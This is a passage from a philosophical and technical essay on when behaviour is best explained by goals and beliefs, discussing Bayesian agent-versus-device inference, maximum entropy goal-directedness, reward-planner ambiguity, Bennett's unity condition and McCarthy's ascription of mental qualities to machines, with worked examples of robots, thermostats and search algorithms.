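Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, treat the choice as a problem for Bayes' rule. Their "devices" are rules from inputs to outputs, and their "agents" usually choose the best action for some goal. The observer averages the predictions of many devices, weighted by their prior probabilities, and does the same for many agents. Each average, called a mixture, gives a probability M to the whole sequence of actions. If agents and devices are equally likely beforehand, then

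P(agent | actions) = M(agents) / (M(agents) + M(devices))

Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. A device's next move depends on its last move and what is in the cell ahead, which makes 24 possible situations. The device mixture initially gives each of the four moves a probability of 1/4 in every situation. If the triangle has made the same move on all *n* earlier visits to a situation, the mixture gives that move a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 4) on the next visit.

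An agent knows the map and wants to reach one particular balloon. If its first *n* moves all followed a shortest route, its next move will too with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is divided equally among the equally good moves. An agent can therefore make mistakes, but a long record of good moves makes a mistake less likely.

The table gives the negative natural logarithm of the probability that each mixture assigned to a run. Lower numbers are better, and a difference of 1 multiplies the odds in favour of the better mixture by about 2.7.

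| Run | Devices | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Circling | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Roundabout route to a balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 |
| Changing target, agents may switch goals | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| Changing target, agents keep one goal | 64.49 | 92.14 |

A triangle that circles in open space keeps returning to a few situations and responds to each in the same way every time, so the device mixture soon predicts its moves well. The agent mixture does worse on this run than giving every move a probability of 1/4, which would score 34.7 over the 25 steps. On the straight route, the agent mixture leads by 6.85, so the odds are about 940 to 1 that the triangle is an agent. The agent mixture also predicts better on the roundabout route, which took 66 steps instead of the 36 needed, because more than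 half of the moves still brought the triangle closer to the balloon.

Neither mixture predicts the random run well. Giving every move a probability of 1/4 would score 138.6 over the 100 steps, which is better than both. Bayes' rule still gives devices a probability of 92%, because it compares only the two descriptions. An observer should therefore check that the winning description also predicts better than guessing.

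In the last run, the triangle heads for one balloon and then turns towards another, which a model of an agent with one fixed goal predicts poorly. Orseau and colleagues also tried modelling agents that switch goals at step *t* with probability 1/(*t* + 1). Each switch lowers the description's prior probability, so an observer can't explain every turn by inventing a new goal. In this run, the improvement in the predictions far outweighs that reduction.

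These agents know the map, so the experiments test explanations by goals but not by beliefs. Explaining behaviour by a goal and the actual situation, without attributing beliefs, is called the teleological stance. In the general version of the method, agents can be uncertain about their environment and learn about it by Bayes' rule.

### Priors, lists of goals and economy of description

The equal starting odds make little difference to most of these verdicts. An observer would conclude that the triangle on the straight route was a device only if they gave agents a prior probability below about 0.1%. Only the random run is close, and changing its verdict would still require a prior for agents above 92%.

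The list of goals matters more. Dividing the prior equally among four goals lowers the log-probability that the agent mixture gives the run by ln 4, or about 1.4, if only one of them explains the run. With about 3,800 equally likely goals, the agent mixture would lose its lead on the straight route, unless some of the extra goals also explained that route. A short list, however, can leave out a good explanation. Orseau and colleagues accept that one might be tempted to say the wall-following triangle wants to avoid walls, but reply that it seems less like an agent once someone describes it by a simple rule for turning at walls. Their list of goals contains only balloons, so the table doesn't compare that rule with a goal about walls.

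An observer could avoid hand-picking a list of descriptions by considering every description that a computer could run and giving each a prior of 2^(−n), where n is its length in bits. This prior favours shorter descriptions, and simplicity is also part of Dennett's view. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* summarises that view as saying that beliefs and desires correspond to patterns that predict behaviour unusually well for how simple they are.

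Orseau and colleagues use the example of the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network plays well without searching ahead, so it is entirely reactive. Writing out its weights would take far more space than writing "it wants to win at the game of go". They consider a thermostat a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple.

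But the sentence about Go doesn't predict any move unless the observer can also work out which moves are good. If the description has to include a method for doing so, the goal and the method together form a program that turns positions into moves, and that program is itself a mechanical description. Orseau and colleagues make the same point in general terms. When only length counts, describing an agent as a device is longer than describing it by beliefs and goals by at most a fixed amount, the length of the program that turns goals into actions. This limit holds however long the observer watches.

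Counting computing time as well as length creates the opposite problem. If the observer penalises devices for the time they take but doesn't penalise agents for the time they spend planning, almost everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by, for example, doubling the number of bits counted for a goal. They don't explain why the factor should be two, so whether a system is classed as an agent would depend on a number the observer had to choose.

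### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, avoid the need for a list of devices by comparing a goal with random behaviour. They express the goal as a utility function. For every average utility that some policy could achieve, they find the most random policy that achieves it. This produces a family of policies that ranges from the best possible through pure chance to the worst possible. Maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, measures how much better the best-fitting member of this family predicts the system than chance does:

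MEG = max over β of the average of [ln π_β(*a*) − ln(1/*k*)]

Here *a* is the action the system takes, *k* is the number of available actions, and π_β is the member of the family with "rationality" β. For several decisions, the terms for each are added. For a single decision, π_β chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(β × expected utility), so it chooses uniformly at random when β is zero.

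In their example, a mouse has cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability, and moves towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The best-fitting policy also moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, so e^β/(e^β + e^−β) = 0.8 and β is ln 2. The average log probability of the mouse's moves under this policy is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Under a policy that chooses at random, it is ln 0.5 = −0.69. The MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese has a MEG of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

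A mouse that always moves away from the cheese also has a MEG of 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues think this makes sense for a measure of how unlikely the behaviour is to be an accident, though they mention the option of giving such a mouse a negative score. A mouse that always goes right, wherever the cheese is, has a MEG of zero for cheese, because its behaviour is perfectly predictable but knowing about cheese doesn't help to predict it. For the goal of ending up on the right-hand side, its MEG is 0.69.

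MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in a small grid with a goal square at one corner, a cliff along the top edge, and wind that sometimes pushes the agent towards the cliff. When they made a good policy act randomly more often, its MEG fell towards zero. They then enlarged the goal region from one square to four. The MEG of the optimal policy for the true goal fell, because more policies now did well and success was weaker evidence that a policy was aiming for that goal. When they instead searched for the goal that best fitted the policy, MEG stayed high. The policy always went to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal containing only those squares fitted it better than the true one.

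The measure also can't reliably distinguish ends from means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's decisions affect an outcome only through an intermediate step, its MEG for that step is at least as high as its MEG for the outcome. For example, if a delivery robot can affect a patient's recovery only by bringing medicine to the ward, its MEG for bringing the medicine will be at least as high as its MEG for the recovery.

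The observer must also decide what the goal may be about. If it may be about the actions themselves, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, just as any behaviour fits some belief-goal description. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting the observer exclude actions from the goal, but an observer who leaves out the variable that matters will get a score that is too low. They therefore treat a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal, not as evidence that there is none. The observer also needs to be able to run other policies in the same environment, and the computation may be impractical for large problems.

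The main limitation of MEG for choosing between descriptions, though, is that chance is a weak baseline. Both robots at the fork, the one that calculates expected times and the one that follows "right if the sensor reads 'blocked'", have a MEG of 0.69 for short trips. A high score shows that the goal predicts the turns better than chance, but not that it predicts them better than the one-line rule.

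Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that such measures can't be objective. In a maze without cheese, every path is equally good for getting cheese, so an observer can't distinguish a mouse that wants cheese from one that wanders at random. They also ask how to separate similar goals, such as winning a tennis match and winning it within a set time. If two mice react to each other, the observer has to model what each expects of the other, and the calculation soon becomes impractical. They conclude that a score indicates only how well a formal model fits a system.

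The examples show that the observer's choices affect the score, but the conclusion seems too strong. A measure of evidence should give a MEG of zero in the maze without cheese, because the mouse's path there is no evidence about its interest in cheese. Once an observer has stated the goal, the variables and the environment, anyone who does the calculation will get the same number. The fit between a stated model and a system is a fact about both, even though someone had to choose the model.

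### Failing at a goal

In MacDermott and colleagues' first experiment, MEG fell as the policy got worse at its task. A system that tries and fails can look like one that isn't trying. *Goal-directedness*, an essay on judging explanations of behaviour, gives the example of a wasp in a sugar-water trap. The outcome fits a desire to be in the trap better than a desire for sugar. Similarly, a chess player who usually loses to a stronger opponent may seem to want to lose.

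One remedy is to measure ability separately. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures how far language models use their relevant capabilities towards a given goal. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method of this kind, which estimates a system's capabilities in controlled tests and then calculates the best it could do with them. For example, if a robot can open only 6 doors in 10, it can be expected to reach at most 6 rooms in 10, and reaching only 3 suggests that it isn't fully using its ability. This helps an observer who already knows the goal, but not one who is trying to find it.

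*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also starts with capability tests, because consistent failure may reflect a lack of ability. It then changes the environment in controlled ways, adds tasks with several goals, and uses probes to examine the agent's internal representations. Changing the environment comes closer to independent variation than scoring one fixed task does.

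*Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes FIT-Eval, a protocol by Chiappetta and Mahari that grades an AI system's purpose, foresight, volition and commitment over time, and turns the grades into thresholds for managing risk. To grade purpose, evaluators check whether the system's goal stays stable when instructions are ambiguous or someone tries to redirect it. Stability alone is weak evidence of a goal, since no one could redirect a device that outputs 0, 1, 0, 1 whatever its input.

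The essay about the wasp suggests a more general remedy: including the system's limits in the explanation. The observer could specify how many positions a chess player can examine per move, what it can't see and what it gets wrong. The observer can then say that the losing player wants to win but can't see far enough ahead. This description is fairer, but it also gives the observer more freedom in choosing a goal, because almost any action can serve almost any goal if the system reasons badly enough.

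### Separating goals from errors of reasoning

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, make this problem precise by dividing an explanation of behaviour into a reward function and a planner. The planner turns the reward function into a policy, and includes any biases and mistakes. They assume the observer already knows the whole policy, so further observation can't help.

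The robot at the fork turns right if its sensor reads "blocked" and left otherwise. Each row of the table explains exactly those turns.

| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| Short trips | Chooses the best option |
| Long trips | Chooses the worst option |
| None | Follows the rule, whatever the reward |
| 1 point for each turn that follows the rule | Chooses the turn with the highest immediate reward |
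| −1 point for each turn that follows the rule | Chooses the turn with the lowest immediate reward |

It would be natural to choose the simplest row, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't work. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces a pair. Applying the planner to the reward takes little code, so a program for any pair that fits is nearly a program for the policy. The policy is therefore never much more complex than the pair. The bottom three rows need only the policy and a few more lines of code, so they are always close to the simplest explanation possible. The second row is the first with two minus signs added. (Someone could invent a programming language that made the right pair very short, but Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable.)

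Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation of a human being that most people would accept is much more complex than these alternatives. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation would have to specify the size of this bias and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of their argument is a conjecture, which they support with examples instead of a proof.

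Every row predicts the same turns, so the result doesn't harm prediction. It matters to someone who wants to help the robot reach its goal, because a helper who believed the second row would send it the slow way. The result also confirms the limit on economy of description in Orseau and colleagues' work. The third row is the mechanical description with an empty space for the reward, so it can't be much longer than the others.

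Armstrong and Mindermann note that people nevertheless often agree about what others want. They infer that people share normative assumptions, meaning assumptions that go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation. Dennett's assumption that a system is rational can be one, because it rules out a planner that always chooses the worst option. MacDermott and colleagues don't count the actions themselves as goals, which rules out the last two rows.

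Intervening on the system also helps. Suppose an engineer adds noise to the robot's stored objective and the turns change as the first row predicts. The third row then fails, because under it no reward can affect behaviour. The second row can still be defended, since an observer can always say that the robot wants the opposite of its stored objective and chooses badly. No experiment on the objective alone can refute this claim, but it predicts nothing new and uses "wants" in an unhelpful way.

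### Predicting behaviour in new situations

An observer rarely knows the whole policy, so two descriptions may both fit the behaviour seen so far but predict different behaviour next. *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* describes a robot that moves forward, scans its surroundings with a camera, and fires a laser at anything that registers as blue. An observer would probably conclude that it wants to reduce the amount of blue in the world. But if a grey projector displays a blue hologram, the robot fires repeatedly at the hologram and ignores the projector. With a lens that makes yellow things look blue, it fires at yellow things and does nothing about the lens.

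Suppose an observer thinks a well-informed blue-minimiser would fire at the projector 95% of the time and at the hologram 5% of the time, while a robot that follows the camera rule would do the reverse. A thousand shots at ordinary blue objects wouldn't change the odds between the two descriptions, because both predict those shots equally well. One shot at the hologram would multiply the odds in favour of the camera rule by 19.

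The essay concludes that the robot executes behaviour and doesn't maximise anything. An observer could revise the goal, perhaps to "minimise whatever looks blue to the current camera, except holograms", but the essay compares this to overfitting a curve. In a comment, Wei Dai imagines a different robot that behaves the same way. It models the world as a grid of coloured cells, predicts that any blue cell it shoots will change colour, and prefers fewer blue cells. This robot has a goal and a false belief, and it would also fire at the hologram. The hologram test therefore counts against describing the robot as a well-informed blue-minimiser, but not against every description in terms of beliefs and goals.

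The essay also describes adding a human-level intelligence to the original robot as a side module and teaching it exactly how projectors work. The robot still fires at the hologram. Because the module has no effect on the laser, this information isn't a belief of the whole robot in the sense used here. A better test would change the prediction that Dai's robot makes about a cell, a kind of prediction the original robot doesn't make. If Dai's robot predicted that shooting a certain cell would leave it blue, its preference would give it no reason to fire there.

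Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gives a similar pair of examples in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*. One program plays noughts and crosses by working through the rules to find the best move, and another looks up the same moves in a table. Nobody could tell them apart in ordinary play. If the rules change so that three in a row loses, the first program still plays perfectly and the second loses to almost anyone.

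Shah also objects to relying on the intentional stance to predict what AI systems will do in circumstances nobody has observed. If an agent is by definition a system whose behaviour the stance predicts reliably, then calling something an agent doesn't explain why the predictions should remain reliable. A good fit so far is compatible with both the lookup table and the program that uses the rules. Shah suggests that people may describe a system in terms of goals only because they know too little about it to do better. In that case, they should be much less certain when they apply the description to extreme situations.

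One reply to Shah is that the definition can require successful prediction in new situations as well as familiar ones. This is a better standard, but an observer can't use it to tell in advance which systems will meet it. Shah thinks that takes further evidence, such as how the system works, what its training tends to produce, or how similar systems have behaved. For example, someone who knows that the first noughts-and-crosses program reads the rules before choosing a move could predict, before seeing it play, that it would cope with the reversed game.

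## Whether a system with one objective needs an intentional explanation

Shah suggests that people describe a system in terms of goals only because they know too little about it. If so, knowing exactly how the system works should make the description unnecessary. A household thermostat seems to support this. It has one objective, and anyone can learn its mechanism in a minute and then explain its behaviour without mentioning goals. This is less clear for a route planner or a chess program, which may also have only one objective.

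### Bennett's unity condition

In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett considers a thermostat set to 68 degrees. One can say that it does what it can to keep the room close to 68, or that its switch closes when its temperature falls to 66 and opens when it rises to 70. The second description covers the same behaviour without mentioning 68 as a goal, and a single kind of causal chain explains that behaviour. Bennett concludes that the second description should prevail and that the first is false.

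He generalises this into what he calls the unity condition. A system's behaviour deserves a belief-goal description only if that description unites a class of inputs and outputs that no single mechanistic generalisation covers. For him, a mechanistic generalisation links one sensory kind of input to one motor kind of output, though each kind may vary in the values of a few parameters. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* gives the example of an animal that waves its tentacles and brings them towards its mouth whenever it detects a trace of a certain chemical in the water. The chemical rule covers every case, so the behaviour doesn't meet the condition, even though an observer could say that the animal wants food and thinks this will bring some.

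An animal that hunts rabbits responds to many sights, smells and sounds, and it may run, dig, swim or keep still. The situations are alike only in that each offers evidence of something the animal could do to get food, and the movements are alike only in that each is likely to get it food. Nobody could state either similarity by describing just the stimuli and the muscles. Describing the animal in terms of beliefs and goals therefore groups events that a physiologist's description would leave unconnected, and it supports predictions such as "It will go after that rabbit somehow".

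A chameleon that catches a fly with its tongue may or may not need an intentional explanation, depending on the mechanism behind the behaviour. The chameleon seems to want the fly and to think that flicking its tongue will get it. If biologists found a simple mechanism in which a few numbers for the fly's position determine a few numbers for the tongue's movement, Bennett expects that thoughtful people would respond "Oh, so that's all it was!" and stop saying that the chameleon wants and thinks. He takes this reaction as evidence for the unity condition. He also allows for degrees, so a pattern that uses thousands of mechanisms deserves a belief-goal description more than one that uses five.

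Bennett reports two objections to the condition. Donald Davidson thought it implied that an animal could lose its beliefs and desires when somebody discovered a single mechanism behind its behaviour. Bennett replies that the condition depends on whether a single mechanism exists, not on whether anyone knows about it. Christopher Peacocke objected that, under the condition, a creature with only one way of catching flies could never have an intentional explanation. Bennett replies that he sees no strong reason to credit the creature with thoughts if one kind of stimulus always triggers one kind of movement. But if many different clues trigger the same movement, the inputs have no simple unity, so the creature satisfies the condition.

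These replies are reasonable, but "false" is too strong a word for the description of the thermostat. If two descriptions predict the same thing about every movement of the switch, and one is correct, the other makes no wrong predictions either. Bennett could answer that the variety he requires is part of what "want" means, and cite people's reaction to the chameleon as evidence. But people might react the same way if they had merely decided that talk of wanting was unnecessary.

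### A goal that never changes

Another argument applies specifically to single-objective systems. Suppose the delivery robot turns left at the fork on Monday and right on Tuesday. Its preference for short trips can't explain the difference, because it was the same on both days. The change in its sensor reading from "clear" to "blocked" can explain it. More generally, a fixed goal never explains why a system acts differently on different occasions.

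This argument fits what McCarthy (1979) expects of such descriptions in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, though neither he nor Bennett makes it. McCarthy writes that ascribing a mental quality to a machine has to help distinguish its present state from its past or future states, from the state it would have in other conditions, or from the states of other machines. Ascribing a fixed goal does not help with the comparison over time.

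A system's single goal can help explain how it differs from other machines. A robot built to inspect trolleys would turn left on "blocked" and right on "clear", and only its goal distinguishes it from the delivery robot. The delivery robot's goal also explains why it turns right instead of left on "blocked". Similarly, gravity explains why a stone fell once someone let go of it, but not why they dropped it on Tuesday instead of Monday.

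McCarthy explains how something can matter even if it never changes. He would call an output a deliberate action if it would have been different had the machine's intentions been different. To make sense of this, he imagines a theory in which a quantity *u* depends on *x*, *y* and *z*, and equals 3 when all of them are 1 and 5 when *x* is 2 and the others are 1. Within the theory, "if *x* were 2, *u* would be 5" is true even if *x* has always been 1. In the world, changing *x* might also change *y*, so the statement has a definite meaning only relative to a theory that treats them as separate. The code of the robot that calculates expected times has separate parts like these, but the one-line rule has no part that could play the role of *x*.

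A sceptic can still express a fixed goal as a rule about probabilities, such as "turn right if the probability of a blockage is above 0.4", but that threshold is right only when the right corridor takes 6 minutes. If it takes 8, the threshold becomes 0.6, and the preference for short trips explains the change. Without that preference, the sceptic needs either a new threshold for every pair of corridors or a formula that calculates it from the travel times, and that formula would just compare trip times again.

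### When the facts are enough

Even if an explanation needs the goal, it may not need the belief. The psychologists Gergely Csibra and György Gergely introduced the term "teleological stance" for a way of explaining actions without beliefs, which they attribute to infants. An observer who takes this stance expects the agent to reach its goal efficiently in the actual circumstances, which works as long as the agent's beliefs match reality. If a planner's map is complete and correct, "it took the courtyard route because that is the shortest" predicts the same behaviour as "it took the courtyard route because it believed that to be the shortest", so the prediction doesn't need the belief.

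The teleological stance mispredicts one in five turns by the robot at the fork. Given the robot's goal and the actual state of the corridor, the stance predicts a left turn when the corridor is clear and a right turn when it is blocked. But the robot's sensor is wrong one time in five, and the robot then turns the other way. An observer could count the sensor reading as part of the circumstances, but turning right because of a false reading would serve the goal only if the reading were true.

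Some philosophers think an explanation can handle such errors without starting from beliefs. Butterfill (2001), in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, gives the example of Ashwin, who buys lilies to cheer Sarah up. His reason might be that she likes lilies, or that she appreciates any gift of flowers. A "Mentalist" holds that which reason it is depends on the belief he acts on, while a "Teleologist" such as Ruth Millikan holds that it depends on the conditions under which this kind of action has normally succeeded. Both accept that beliefs are among the causes of the action. Butterfill points out that they could always agree about which considerations explain an action and still disagree about why they do.

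The Teleologist can explain why the hospital robot's trip failed by saying that its search normally leads to quick trips only if the doors on the map are open, and that this time one was locked. But to predict which door would stop the robot, an observer has to know what the map shows. In the belief-goal description, the map is the robot's belief, whatever a philosopher decides about the source of the robot's reasons.

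### How a goal-based explanation comes to need beliefs

A thought experiment from the philosophy of mind uses causation to introduce beliefs. A scientist who understands physics, but has no notion of beliefs or goals, studies a blob one centimetre wide. In each trial, a machine releases a ball down a rugged slope, and within five seconds the ball drops out of one of two chutes ten centimetres apart. The scientist's records show that the blob was directly under the correct chute within five seconds in more than 90% of trials, and that it never exceeded a certain speed. She has no record of its path, and she wants to predict which side of the midline between the chutes it will be on after three seconds.

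She can work backwards from where the blob usually ends up. If its top speed is 2 centimetres a second, it has to be within 4 centimetres of the chute at the third second to reach it by the fifth. The chute is 5 centimetres from the line, so the blob must already be on the chute's side of the line. This reasoning uses a later event to predict an earlier one, much as a goal-based explanation does, but it involves nothing like a belief.

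It often gives a limit instead of an exact probability. Suppose half the trials use release settings that usually send the ball left, the ball follows its settings 99% of the time, and the blob ends up under the ball 90% of the time. After a "left" setting, the blob can end up on the right because the ball went right, which happens in 0.5% of all trials, or because the blob missed the ball, which happens in at most 10% of all trials. Together these make up at most 10.5% of all trials, or 21% of those with a "left" setting, so the blob goes left in at least 79% of them.

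If the scientist knew the blob's mechanism, she could calculate its path forwards instead. She could also try to describe its behaviour in terms of the ball's release, but the slope is so rugged that the settings that send the ball left look like an arbitrary list of numbers. The goal-based explanation, "the blob ends up where the ball comes out", is short. If every ball launched to the left came out on the left, she could say that the blob goes left when the ball is launched left, and she would not need the goal-based explanation. This is close to Bennett's point about the chameleon.

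In a second experiment, a lead-lined box closes around the slope shortly after the release. The scientist then switches on a magnetic field inside the box, which diverts a ball from the first chute to the second. By the original reasoning, the blob should head for the second chute, because the ball will come out there. But physical influences must travel through space to reach the blob, and the box blocks any from the diverted ball. The blob must therefore move towards the first chute, as it would have without the field. If the experiment confirms this, the scientist can predict the blob's failure from the same records of its past successes.

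To do so, she has to imagine an ordinary situation in which nobody diverted the ball, and ask what would put the blob under the ball there. This situation plays the role of a belief, and being under the ball plays the role of a goal. The general principle is that a system acts in ways that would achieve its goal if its belief were true. Bennett's account in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* allows for mistakes in a similar way. On that account, we compare each situation with similar ones in which the animal really could get food, and expect the animal to do what would probably work in those.

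The argument shows that someone who explains behaviour by goals will need something like beliefs as soon as facts can change without affecting the system. It applies to single-objective systems, since the blob has only one goal throughout. It doesn't show that goal-based explanation was necessary, which depended on the slope being rugged and the blob's mechanism being unknown. The "belief" is also thin, because it comes from what is typical of the blob's surroundings, and the scientist never finds out whether anything inside the blob stores it.

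A thermostat meets only one of these two requirements. If a lamp keeps its sensor at 70 while the room is at 60, a teleological explanation wrongly predicts that the heating will come on, while "it believes that the room is warm" correctly predicts that it won't. But "the switch opens at 70" also predicts this, as long as one remembers that 70 is the sensor's temperature. The thermostat's information can therefore be false, but its mechanism is so simple that nobody needs to mention its information or its goal to explain what it does.

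### Systems whose workings are known

Dennett defends the intentional stance on more practical grounds. The owner of the alarm clock he discusses in *Intentional Systems Theory* (2007) doesn't need it, because the design stance is enough to predict when the clock will ring, even without knowing whether it contains gears or a chip. An opponent who can't work through a chess computer's program in time needs the intentional stance to predict its moves.

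Bennett objects that Dennett relies too much on ignorance to justify the intentional stance, and that Dennett sometimes writes as if it needed no justification. He thinks it would be "a sad day for belief and desire" if not knowing the chemistry were the best reason for talking about beliefs. However, a mechanism can be unwieldy even for someone who knows it completely, and McCarthy gives reasons for ascribing beliefs to a program even when the whole listing is available.

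McCarthy gives several reasons for ascribing beliefs to a program even when its listing is available. The listing does not give the program's present state, which may be hard to observe, and simulating the program and its surroundings might be a billion times too slow. Ascribing beliefs may also allow general conclusions that no finite number of simulations could establish. The beliefs and goals may be close to the structure the designer had in mind, so an engineer can diagnose a fault as a false belief and then read only the part of the code that produced it. McCarthy describes all his reasons as ways of coping with limits on what people can find out and use.

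In McCarthy's most extreme example, the observers have complete information about the mechanism. He imagines computers built as patterns in John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a fixed rule. Each computer has the rule and the initial state of the whole grid, but simulating the grid takes longer than the grid takes to run, so the computer can't calculate the current state in time. No shortcut could work for every pattern, because a computer that could predict its own future could also be programmed to do the opposite of what it predicted. McCarthy claims, without proof, that a computer would need to ascribe beliefs and purposes to the others in order to compete or cooperate with them. This need comes from being inside the grid, since a much faster computer outside it could run the rule to predict what happens.

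McCarthy also discusses thermostats but reaches a different conclusion from Bennett. His example turns the heat on a degree below its setting and off a degree above. He ascribes to it three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and the goal that the room should be OK. He ascribes no beliefs to it about the weather, or even about whether the heat is on. McCarthy agrees that nobody needs these beliefs to study thermostats, but he maintains, partly to provoke people who regard such talk as sloppy, that ascribing them is legitimate.

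He found some use for belief talk when the upstairs of his house became too hot. Perhaps the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that the rooms were too cold, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was. In fact, a controller was trying to turn off the hot water, but a valve had stuck. Each hypothesis pointed to a different part to inspect. A plumber could have stated all three without mentioning beliefs, as "this sensor reads low", "that sensor reads low" and "the valve doesn't close", so the belief talk was convenient but not necessary. It can help more when users know nothing about the mechanism. One electric blanket maker warned customers that a control left on a cold window sill will "think" the whole room is cold and overheat the bed.

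### Many mechanisms for one goal

Under Bennett's condition, a thermostat needs no belief-goal description because it has only one mechanism, not because it has only one objective. The condition applies to one goal at a time, and Bennett illustrates it with an animal whose standing desires never change. An animal that pursued only food, but in thousands of different ways, would easily satisfy the condition, while an animal with twenty goals, each served by one reflex, would fail it for every one of them.

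To apply the condition to software, we have to decide whether a program's source code counts as one mechanistic generalisation. It can't count merely because the trivial statement "the program outputs whatever its code produces" covers every case. By that standard, the laws of physics would provide one generalisation for the rabbit-hunting animal too, and nothing would satisfy the condition.

Bennett's definition is narrower, because it allows only a few parameters to vary. He also argues that any physical system that reasons must contain a vast number of mechanisms, and that two mechanisms can share most of their parts. One loop of code that runs on every map can therefore count as many mechanisms. But he wrote the definition for animals, which makes it hard to apply to A*. All of A*'s inputs are maps and all of its outputs are routes, which sounds like one sensory kind and one motor kind,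 so the argument that A* contains many mechanisms has to rest on the limit on parameters.

On the map with S, A, B and G, a rule for choosing the route compares two sums, each of two corridor times, which is not much more complicated than the chameleon example. A grid of streets ten blocks by ten has 184,756 routes from the south-west corner to the north-east that only go north or east. A rule that compared them one by one would need a sum for each.

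| System | What varies | Rule that does not work out which option is best |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | One temperature | Close at 66, open at 70 |
| A*, always the same map and destination | Nothing | "At S, go to B" |
| A*, any map | Every corridor and its cost | A separate entry for each map |
| Bayesian optimisation | The list of results so far | A separate entry for each list |
| Chess engine | The position | A separate entry for each position |

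The first two rows fail Bennett's condition, and the other three satisfy it. Both A* rows describe the same code with the same kind of objective, so their different results come from the variety of situations, not the number of goals.

A sceptic can correctly reply that the code of A* is much shorter than a list of entries and is still a mechanical description. The code is short because it computes the lowest-cost route for each map, so it captures the same pattern as the belief-goal description. Unlike the thermostat's switching temperatures, it does not reveal a simpler underlying pattern. The code is therefore not a single mechanistic generalisation in Bennett's sense, but someone who has it may lack nothing that the belief-goal description could supply.

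Bennett adds a second requirement because a system might satisfy the first by coincidence. Suppose Joe knows of forty cities with a ward system of government and hates all of them, and no others, for forty unrelated reasons. "Joe hates cities with ward systems" is true, but it gives no reason to expect him to hate the next one. Similarly, if an animal had many mechanisms for getting food by chance, seeing some of them would be no evidence of others. To predict an unseen one, an observer needs a reason why the animal has such mechanisms. Evolution, a designer or the animal's own ability to learn could provide that reason.

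Algorithms usually meet this requirement, since someone wrote or trained them to serve an objective. So does the lookup table for noughts and crosses from the previous section, if its maker filled in every entry to avoid losing. Bennett accepts a similar case in animals whose hard-wired instincts produce complicated behaviour that experience cannot change. An observer could explain their behaviour by their goals, even though they would cope well only until their surroundings changed. The table satisfies Bennett's unity condition because its entries share little except that each is a good move, but it fails independent variation because nobody can give it a new goal without rewriting the entries. An observer who used Bennett's condition alone would wrongly predict the table's moves if the rules changed so that three in a row loses.

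### Prediction, understanding and design

Predicting a thermostat never requires a description in terms of beliefs and goals. A person playing against a chess engine does need one, even with access to its code, because nobody can run the code by hand during a game. A second computer running the same engine with the same settings and search limits can usually predict its moves without such a description. For Bayesian optimisation, the description saves little work, because predicting the next trial exactly means computing the posterior and the acquisition score, as the code does. With A*, a person can often see the shortest route on a simple map without following the search, but the map has to be the one the program uses, including its mistakes.

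Understanding often requires a statement about many cases at once. The theorem about A* covers every map with positive costs and every estimate that never exceeds the true remaining cost. No number of runs could establish it, so it is an example of the general conclusions McCarthy had in mind. A statement of the theorem can replace the word "belief" with an inequality between two numbers, but it must mention the cheapest route, which is the objective. Similarly, some thermostats contain a metal strip and others a chip, and McCarthy notes that the beliefs ascribed to them vary less than their mechanisms do. "It turns on the heat when the room is too cold" describes both kinds, which an account of how the strip bends does not.

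A designer needs to know the goal even for a single thermostat. The rule "close at 66, open at 70" predicts everything the switch does, but it doesn't explain why an engineer chose those temperatures instead of 60 and 64. The engineer chose them because they are two degrees either side of 68, the temperature the customer wants. If the customer asks for 65, the engineer will change them to 63 and 67. That explanation requires a goal, but the goal belongs to the customer and the engineer, and it would be the same if someone worked the switch by hand.

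## What changes when a system has several goals

If mechanical descriptions often work for single-objective systems because a fixed rule can include an unchanging goal, they should become harder to use as a system gets more goals. Whether they do depends on what "several goals" means.

### Goals at once, in turn and from outside

A hospital robot may pursue several goals at once, such as being both fast and quiet on every trip. It may switch between goals, delivering parcels until its battery runs low and then driving to its charger. Or nurses may set its goals by sending it to whichever ward needs something.

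Suppose the hospital has 100 places and the robot can make any of four moves in each. A reaction table lists one move for each combination of place and goal the robot might have.

| Kind of several goals | Example | Entries in the reaction table |
|---|---|---|
| At once | Fast and quiet, with fixed weights | 100 |
| In turn | The parcel's destination, then the charger | 200 |
| From outside | Any of 100 destinations | 10,000 |

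Once someone has fixed how much speed counts against quiet, a robot that pursues both at the same time needs only one table of best moves, with no more entries than a table for one goal. The robot is therefore still a single-objective system.

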